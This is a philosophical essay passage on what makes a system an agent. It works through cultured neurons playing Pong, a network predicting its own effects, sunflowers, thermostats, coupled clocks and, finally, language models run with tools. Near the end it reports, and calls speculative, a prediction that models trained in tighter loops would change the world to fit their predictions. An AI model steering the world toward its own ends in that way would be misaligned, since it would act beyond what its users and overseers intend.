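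Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) built a closed loop with cells that had never been part of an animal's behaviour. They grew about a million human or rodent cortical cells on each plate of electrodes and connected each culture to a version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses in one region of the culture signalled the ball's position, and activity in another region moved the paddle. The culture received a short, regular stimulus after a hit and several seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss.

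Cultures with this feedback showed "apparent learning" within five minutes, meaning they kept the ball in play for longer. Cultures in the control conditions did not improve. In one, a miss was followed by silence instead of the irregular stimulus, and in another, the ball bounced back even when the paddle missed it.

The control cultures could still move the paddle and so affect the simulated world, but a miss no longer brought the irregular stimulus. Having an effect was not enough for them to improve, which supports the argument from correction over the argument that any difference will do. Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the free energy principle, assuming that the cultures would come to avoid unpredictable input. A simpler possibility is that irregular stimulation disrupts the pattern of activity that has just led to a miss, while patterns that lead to hits persist. Both mechanisms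 require the consequences of the output to return to the cells, but the simpler one doesn't require the culture to predict anything.

The paper's title caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition that doesn't mention feeling. In 2023, a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal that the experiment was evidence of neither sentience nor intelligence. Kagan and colleagues defended their usage in a reply. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the work, nevertheless discusses "silicon sentience" as a moral problem, which shows how easily the word is taken to mean more than its technical definition. A later comparison with machine-learning systems, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, describes the same system as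 showing "simple biological intelligence".

The results show that cultures changed their activity when misses had a particular consequence, and this doesn't depend on either word. Whether it makes a culture an agent depends on the definition. A culture plausibly meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement of affecting later input, but the experimenters set the goal of hitting the ball. Barandiaran and colleagues' standard would require that goal to be a norm of the culture's own, and a missed ball doesn't threaten the cells' survival.

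### A network that predicts its own effects

An experimenter can cut a single link in an artificial network and leave the rest in place. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, did this with a network of 192 internal units that predicts a four-channel signal. The network acts by adding a number to one of the channels. In the closed-loop version, this number depends on the network's internal state. In the control version, Ye replaced it with random noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. The control network is like the carried kitten because its input varies in a similar way but something else produces the variation.

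Ye then removed the action for 2,000 steps. The closed-loop network recovered 74.8% of its baseline accuracy in predicting the signal, and the control network recovered 57.2%. In another experiment, Ye trained both networks to encode whether the action was currently switched on, and they reached accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. After 5,000 more steps without this training and with all weights fixed, the closed-loop network was still 94.9% accurate, while the control network had fallen to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ye concludes that a network maintains a representation of its own activity only while the representation helps it predict.

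Another explanation is that the closed-loop network computes its action from its internal state, so that state contains information about the action before the action's effect returns through the signal. Comparing this network with a control that computes its action in the same way, but whose action doesn't affect the signal, would show how much the loop itself contributes.

Other results from the same study suggest that an internal report can matter more than a loop. Ye tested whether the network's state showed that an action had ended within the last 50 steps, and it did so only 12.3% of the time. An extra input that carried a fading trace of recent actions raised the figure to 56.5%. In both experiments, a random process outside the network chose the actions, so the network came to represent recent actions without a closed loop.

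The evidence is also thin. Ye is an independent researcher, the signals are simple, and most of the figures come from one random seed (a single set of random starting values). Only a comparison of ways to select actions used five seeds.

Ye defines agency as a system's capacity to influence its observations through its actions, so the study assumes a loop and can't test whether agency needs one. The measure of this capacity has two conditions. A predictor given information about the action must do better than one without it, and its errors must grow when Ye replaces that information with zero. The measure works in Ye's network because Ye built in the action's effect on the signal, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, we could count the reading of a thermometer outside an unheated house as the thermometer's action. A predictor given the reading may forecast the indoor temperature better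 than one without it, and will do worse if someone replaces the reading with zero. The thermometer would then meet both conditions, even though moving its needle by hand would not warm the house.

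## Can something be an agent without changing what it tracks?

Whether the tortoise that walks into the shade acts back on the world depends on what its behaviour has to change. We can distinguish three requirements. The effect requirement is that an agent's outputs change something outside it. The loop requirement is that they change the agent's own later inputs. The driver requirement is that they change the driver itself.

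An output here means a change that the system's internal state causes through an effector. Without that restriction, almost anything would meet the effect requirement, because a sleeping person warms the bedroom and a stone rolling downhill can break a window. Each requirement can also call for actual influence or only the capacity for it. The table leaves out negligible back-action.

| System | Does its output change something outside? | Does its output change its own later inputs? | Does its output change its driver? |
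|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in the weather | No | No | No |
| Sunflower facing the sun | Yes, its shadow moves | Yes | No |
| Sprinkler on a timer | Yes | No | No |
| Person who watches and plans but cannot move | Only if released | Only if released | Only if released, and only for some drivers |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Not the weather, but it does change the air at its sensor |

Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day because one side of the stem grows faster than the other. The sun crosses the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, so a flower head that stopped turning at noon would be about 45 degrees off by three o'clock and would catch only 71% of the direct light it would get facing the sun. If it lagged by one hour, it would catch 97%. Turning therefore greatly affects how much light the plant later receives, but it doesn't affect the sun. The plant's shadow also moves, but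 the feedback loop would work equally well if it didn't, since it depends only on the plant's position relative to the light. An internal clock, rather than light, drives part of the turning, and sunflowers under a stationary lamp keep swinging for several days. In this respect they resemble the sprinkler.

The sprinkler meets only the effect requirement, because nothing on the lawn affects its timer. Whether the thermostat meets the driver requirement depends on which process we call the driver. Its sensor responds to the air in the room, which the heater warms. But most changes in that air come from the weather outside, which the heater doesn't affect.

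The driver requirement, that an agent must change what it tracks, excludes too much. A sailor who leaves with the tide doesn't move the tide, and a goalkeeper who reads a penalty kick can't alter the kick. Animals track daylight and the seasons largely because they can't change them and have to prepare for them. The requirement also admits things that aren't agents, such as a thermometer that cools the thimbleful of hot water it measures. A defender could say that an agent has to influence only some of the things it tracks. The sailor then qualifies, because he also tracks the position of the boat and steers it. But this weaker version is hardly different from the loop requirement.

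### Influence and the capacity for it

Carter recounts an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of action, in which a driver's car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls. Frankfurt still counts the coasting as something the driver does, because the driver is ready and able to intervene. A passenger tied up in the back seat follows exactly the same path. The two can't be told apart from any record of the journey, so if an agent had to exert actual influence, the driver would be no more an agent than the passenger.

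Frankfurt also holds that some purposeful movements aren't actions. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This changes how much light reaches the retina, so the eye meets the loop requirement, but the person doesn't guide the movement. A sunflower's turning seems closer to a pupil widening than to a person steering a car, so meeting the loop requirement doesn't settle whether the plant acts.

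An output can cause exactly what a person wanted without being an action. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. This rids him of the weight, but he doesn't control the loosening of his grip. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) takes such cases as a reason to stop defining action by what causes it and to start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

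Suppose a patient wakes during surgery while a muscle-relaxing drug still blocks all her movements. She hears the surgeons talking and plans how to signal to them. If meeting the requirements takes actual influence, she fails all three. Her empowerment over what she hears is also zero, because no command to her muscles can affect it while the drug is working. The coasting driver's empowerment is well above zero, since he can turn the wheel.

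"Capacity" can therefore mean what a system could change as things stand, or what it could change if an obstacle were removed. The driver has both kinds, and the patient has only the second. It would be strange to say that she stopped being an agent when the drug took effect and became one again an hour later. It is more natural to say that she was an agent throughout but couldn't act on her surroundings for that hour. Capacity is therefore a more plausible condition for being an agent than actual influence is, though actual influence is a plausible condition for performing an outward action.

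An animal that is prevented from moving can still show physical evidence of its capacity to move. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses recordings of 109 of the fewer than 400 neurons in an immobilised roundworm, *C. elegans*. The worm's neural activity still passed through seven distinct states, which correspond to crawling forward, slowing, three kinds of reversal and two kinds of turn. Researchers could therefore detect that the machinery for movement was running without releasing the worm. But they had labelled the states using worms that moved freely. If no worm had ever moved, there would be little reason to call one pattern a reversal and another a turn.

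In 1994, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures of roughly this kind, called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but their bodies make any behaviour impossible, and there is no restraint that could be removed to let them act. From outside, they are one-way driven systems like the stone.

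If Weather Watchers are possible, a creature can have a mind without meeting, or even being able to meet, any of the three requirements. This doesn't show that it can be an agent. A Weather Watcher can hope for rain but can't take shelter from it. Someone could reply that it acts when it decides to think about tomorrow's clouds instead of today's. In that case, agency would require an effect on the agent's own later thoughts, but not on the world.

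Requiring only the capacity to act still excludes the stone. Anyone could connect it to a heater and a switch, but those added parts would do the controlling, whereas the patient needs only to have an obstacle removed. The distinction is less clear for someone with a severed spinal cord, who may need an implant to move a robotic arm. But that person already produces the commands that the implant carries, while the stone produces none.

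### Field theory

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, do without all three requirements. They begin with goal-directedness, which they recognise by Nagel's two signs: a system finds its path from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. According to their field theory, this happens when a larger field directs a smaller entity inside it. A dung beetle, for example, gets away from a dung pile by following polarised light in the sky. It needs its eyes and brain, but only the sky carries the information about direction. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

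By this standard, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. Gravity is the field, and the rock reaches the bottom from any height, even if it hits the wall on the way. The biologist Mayr called such processes "teleomatic", meaning that they reach an end simply by following laws of nature. The stone in the sun would presumably be goal-directed too, since the air brings it to the same temperature whether it starts hot or cold.

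The rock is not an agent, however, because Babcock and McShea define agency as control of the self by the self. Both the guiding field and the thing it guides have to be inside the system. They compare two swimmers leaving a beach. A rip current carries one out, no matter how hard she swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children. Their paths may be the same, but a wish for quiet directs the second swimmer's muscles. Babcock and McShea treat that wish as a large pattern of neural activity.

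On this theory, agency depends on where control comes from, regardless of what that control affects. The paralysed patient therefore keeps much of her agency, because her wishes still direct the motor centres of her brain even if her muscles do not respond.

The theory also surprisingly implies that outside guidance reduces agency. A bacterium swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, and in a food gradient its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Without a gradient it wanders aimlessly. Babcock and McShea hold that the wandering bacterium has more agency because nothing outside is directing it, and that a beetle with its view of the sky blocked likewise has more agency than one that can see the sky. A system that follows its surroundings perfectly would have very little agency. This is almost the opposite of a correlation-based test, in which a closer match counts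 towards agency.

One objection is that agency should help an organism, yet the wandering bacterium starves. Babcock and McShea accept that too much agency can hurt an organism. They think agency, like many other biological traits, is most useful in moderation, and that organisms do well by giving some of it up to their surroundings.

That answers the complaint about usefulness, but the comparison with the rip current remains doubtful. The current moves the swimmer whatever she does. The food gradient alters the bacterium's course only through the bacterium's own receptors and rule for tumbling, and with different receptors the same gradient would have no effect. In this respect the gradient resembles the noise on the beach, yet Babcock and McShea treat the swimmer who responds to noise as directing herself. They hold that agency increases with the number and depth of internal levels, so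 they could reply that many more levels lie between the noise and her strokes than between the gradient and the bacterium's tumbling, but the bacterium would then differ from her only in degree.

Babcock and McShea also define control very broadly. A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B, a definition they take from Dennett, who attributes it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. By this definition, the weather controls the stone's temperature. The stone's outer shell also surrounds its core, and changes in the shell's temperature reliably reach the core a little later, so the stone seems to have a small hierarchy of its own. Babcock and McShea say only that a rock has no *significant* internal structure, so they could allow it a trace of agency. They already allow more than a trace to a hurricane, whose rotating winds direct the eye that forms inside them.

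### Modelling as the mark of agency

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* defines an agent as a system that processes information, builds a model of its surroundings and is set up to use that model in later interactions. The model can be as simple as a way of sorting incoming data into categories. This definition excludes complex systems that have no contact with their surroundings and systems that interact with their surroundings but lack a suitable internal structure.

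If an agent must use a model, whether a pure tracker qualifies depends on what counts as using one. A recording thermometer that nobody reads sorts temperatures along a scale and stores them on paper, but yesterday's trace doesn't affect how the instrument responds to the air today, so it seems not to qualify. But if it is enough for stored information to have any influence on the next exchange with the environment, a stone with yesterday's heat in its core qualifies, which is hard to accept.

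The result also depends on how we describe the stone. A stone described by a single temperature lacks the second degree of freedom that the definition requires, but the same stone described as three shells has three. The paper accepts this kind of dependence, saying that an atom can qualify if we regard it as a group of particles but not as a single thing.

The paper's account of representation suggests a stricter reading. Representation has a direction that resemblance lacks, since a map represents a town but the town doesn't represent the map. According to the paper, action supplies this direction, because a model represents its target when an agent uses the model to deal with that target. If so, the stone's match with the air doesn't make the stone a model of the air, any more than it makes the air a model of the stone, and a pure tracker has no model.

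This reading rules out the stone, but it makes modelling depend on action, so it can't replace a requirement to act. It also fits poorly with the paper's claim that a single electron could in principle be an agent, unless any later interaction of the electron counts as an action. The paralysed patient fits more easily, because she plans interactions she would carry out if she could, and the definition depends on what the model is for, whether or not it achieves that purpose.

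The paper discusses the objection that its definition leaves out intention, which many people regard as essential to agency. According to the paper, the definition sets a minimum, to which more complex systems add feedback between internal models, memory and imagined futures. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has proposed a broader notion of agency that would cover every interacting system. In the paper's view, this notion adds nothing to the idea of interaction. The same objection applies to treating the stone as an agent.

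### Is a closed loop enough?

Two pendulum clocks on one beam meet all three requirements with actual influence, because each drives the other through the beam and receives the response. But sharing a beam does not make either clock more of an agent than a clock on a solid wall.

The clocks even correct disturbances. A standard simplified equation for such a pair is

dφ/dt = Δ − k sin φ

Here φ is how far the clocks are from their exact shared pattern, Δ is how fast they would drift apart on separate walls, and k is the coupling strength. If each pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth, and one clock gains five seconds a day on the other, Δ is 2.5 cycles a day. If k is ten times Δ, the clocks settle where sin φ = 0.1, about 5.7 degrees from the exact pattern. After a gentle knock to one clock, the deviation from this angle falls to 37% of its original size in about nine minutes.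 The pair therefore shows both of Nagel's signs of goal-directedness, but only because of how the beam moves.

A loop is therefore not sufficient. Most accounts that include one also require something else, often a norm of the system's own, as in Barandiaran and colleagues' account. The clocks have no such norm, because falling out of step can matter only to their owner. *The Problem of Meaning*, an article on artificial agency and the free energy principle, similarly argues that a computer's information means something only to its users. It proposes that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own if it had to minimise expected free energy, the quantity that adaptive systems use to choose between possible actions in Kirchhoff and colleagues' account. The article also considers the objection that such a system might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may not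 be intelligent, and that genuine autonomy might require a material body.

Other accounts require an agent to have alternatives. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* summarises the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators as requiring an agent to decide between several possibilities, in a way that doesn't reduce to the causes of its separate parts. The clocks seem to decide nothing, since each push has a fixed result. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, everything a person does is fixed in the same sense. Babcock and McShea follow Dennett in replying that what matters is control, not determinism. Someone throwing a pair of dice can't make them land on a chosen number, even though in a deterministic world the throw determines how they land. Having alternatives can then mean that a system would have done something else if its wishes or circumstances had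 been different. The clocks also respond differently to different pushes, so this version needs to specify the wishes or the goal, which again requires a norm.

Another proposed condition is self-maintenance. Moreno and Mossio define agents as systems that maintain their own organisation partly through their effects on their surroundings. Bacteria meet this condition, but viruses don't, because outside a cell they lack the organisation needed for the right kind of interaction. Clocks also fail it, since someone else has to wind and repair them. A hurricane meets at least a loose version of the condition, because it draws energy from the warm air above the ocean and keeps its form for days. A robot that pursues a goal skilfully but depends on people for power and repairs does not. Whether it is a mistake to exclude the robot depends partly on whether its goal has to be its own.

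### Sensors with readers

Once a farmer uses the recording thermometer to decide when to heat the orchard, its readings affect the temperature it tracks. The thermometer then meets even the driver requirement, which the sunflower fails because it doesn't affect the sun. Yet the sunflower has a better claim to be an agent.

A traffic sensor under a road is a similar case. Suppose it counts 1,200 cars an hour, and an online map uses that count to show the road as congested. Some drivers choose another route, and an hour later the sensor counts 900. The sensor's output has changed both the traffic and its own later input.

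In both cases, the loop closes through people who interpret the output and want something. The farmer wants to save the blossom and the drivers want to get home. If the thermometer sticks at 5 °C during a frost, the farmer loses the crop, but the fault counts as a failure only by the farmer's standards. This matches the claim in *The Problem of Meaning* about who information is meaningful to. The farmer and the thermometer together can reasonably count as an agent using an instrument, as a person uses their eyes. That doesn't make the instrument an agent, any more than a single retinal cell is one.

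The farmer could also install an electrical relay that lights the heaters whenever the pen drops below zero, making the thermometer the sensor of a thermostat. No one who understands the output would be reading it, but the threshold would still reflect what the farmer wanted. How readily we count this system as an agent depends on whether we accept a norm that comes from outside it. The farmer would also no longer be there to notice something unusual, such as a fire that warms the thermometer while the far end of the orchard freezes.

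### Text-predicting AI

Similar questions arise for large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, 2024) contrasts the "passive" models that such systems learn with those of living organisms, which have to predict and control what their own actions will make them sense. Organisms constantly test their models by intervening in the world, and the paper argues that this is essential for genuine understanding. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) repeat the contrast and explain that training is passive when the learner is given data that someone else selected. This passivity concerns how a system gets its inputs. A passive learner can still have large effects on the world through its outputs, so it need not be a one-way driven system.

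Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. They treat a model's outputs as actions, because people publish the text, follow the advice and feed the output into other software. Some of the results end up on the internet and then in the training data for later models. In their view, the loop was open or very slow in 2023, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and the effects of a model's outputs mostly didn't reach it. They expected the loop to tighten as developers trained on published outputs, then on conversations with users, and eventually on a continuous stream of both. They also predicted that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. This prediction is more speculative, because in ordinary training the text is already fixed when the model predicts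 it, so training doesn't directly reward a model for having made the text more predictable. It is also unclear whether a successor trained on a model's text is the same system, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that successive models would have to be similar enough to identify with one another.

As of 2026, people widely run such models with tools that search the web, execute code and operate other software. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program receives the effect of its own output within seconds. It therefore meets the effect and loop requirements through actual influence, even if its training was passive and its weights never change. It can also meet the driver requirement, for example when it edits the file it is reading. The coupled clocks meet all three requirements too, so meeting them doesn't establish that the model is an agent. But the word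 "passive" can now describe only how the model learned, because the model acts on its environment when it runs with tools.
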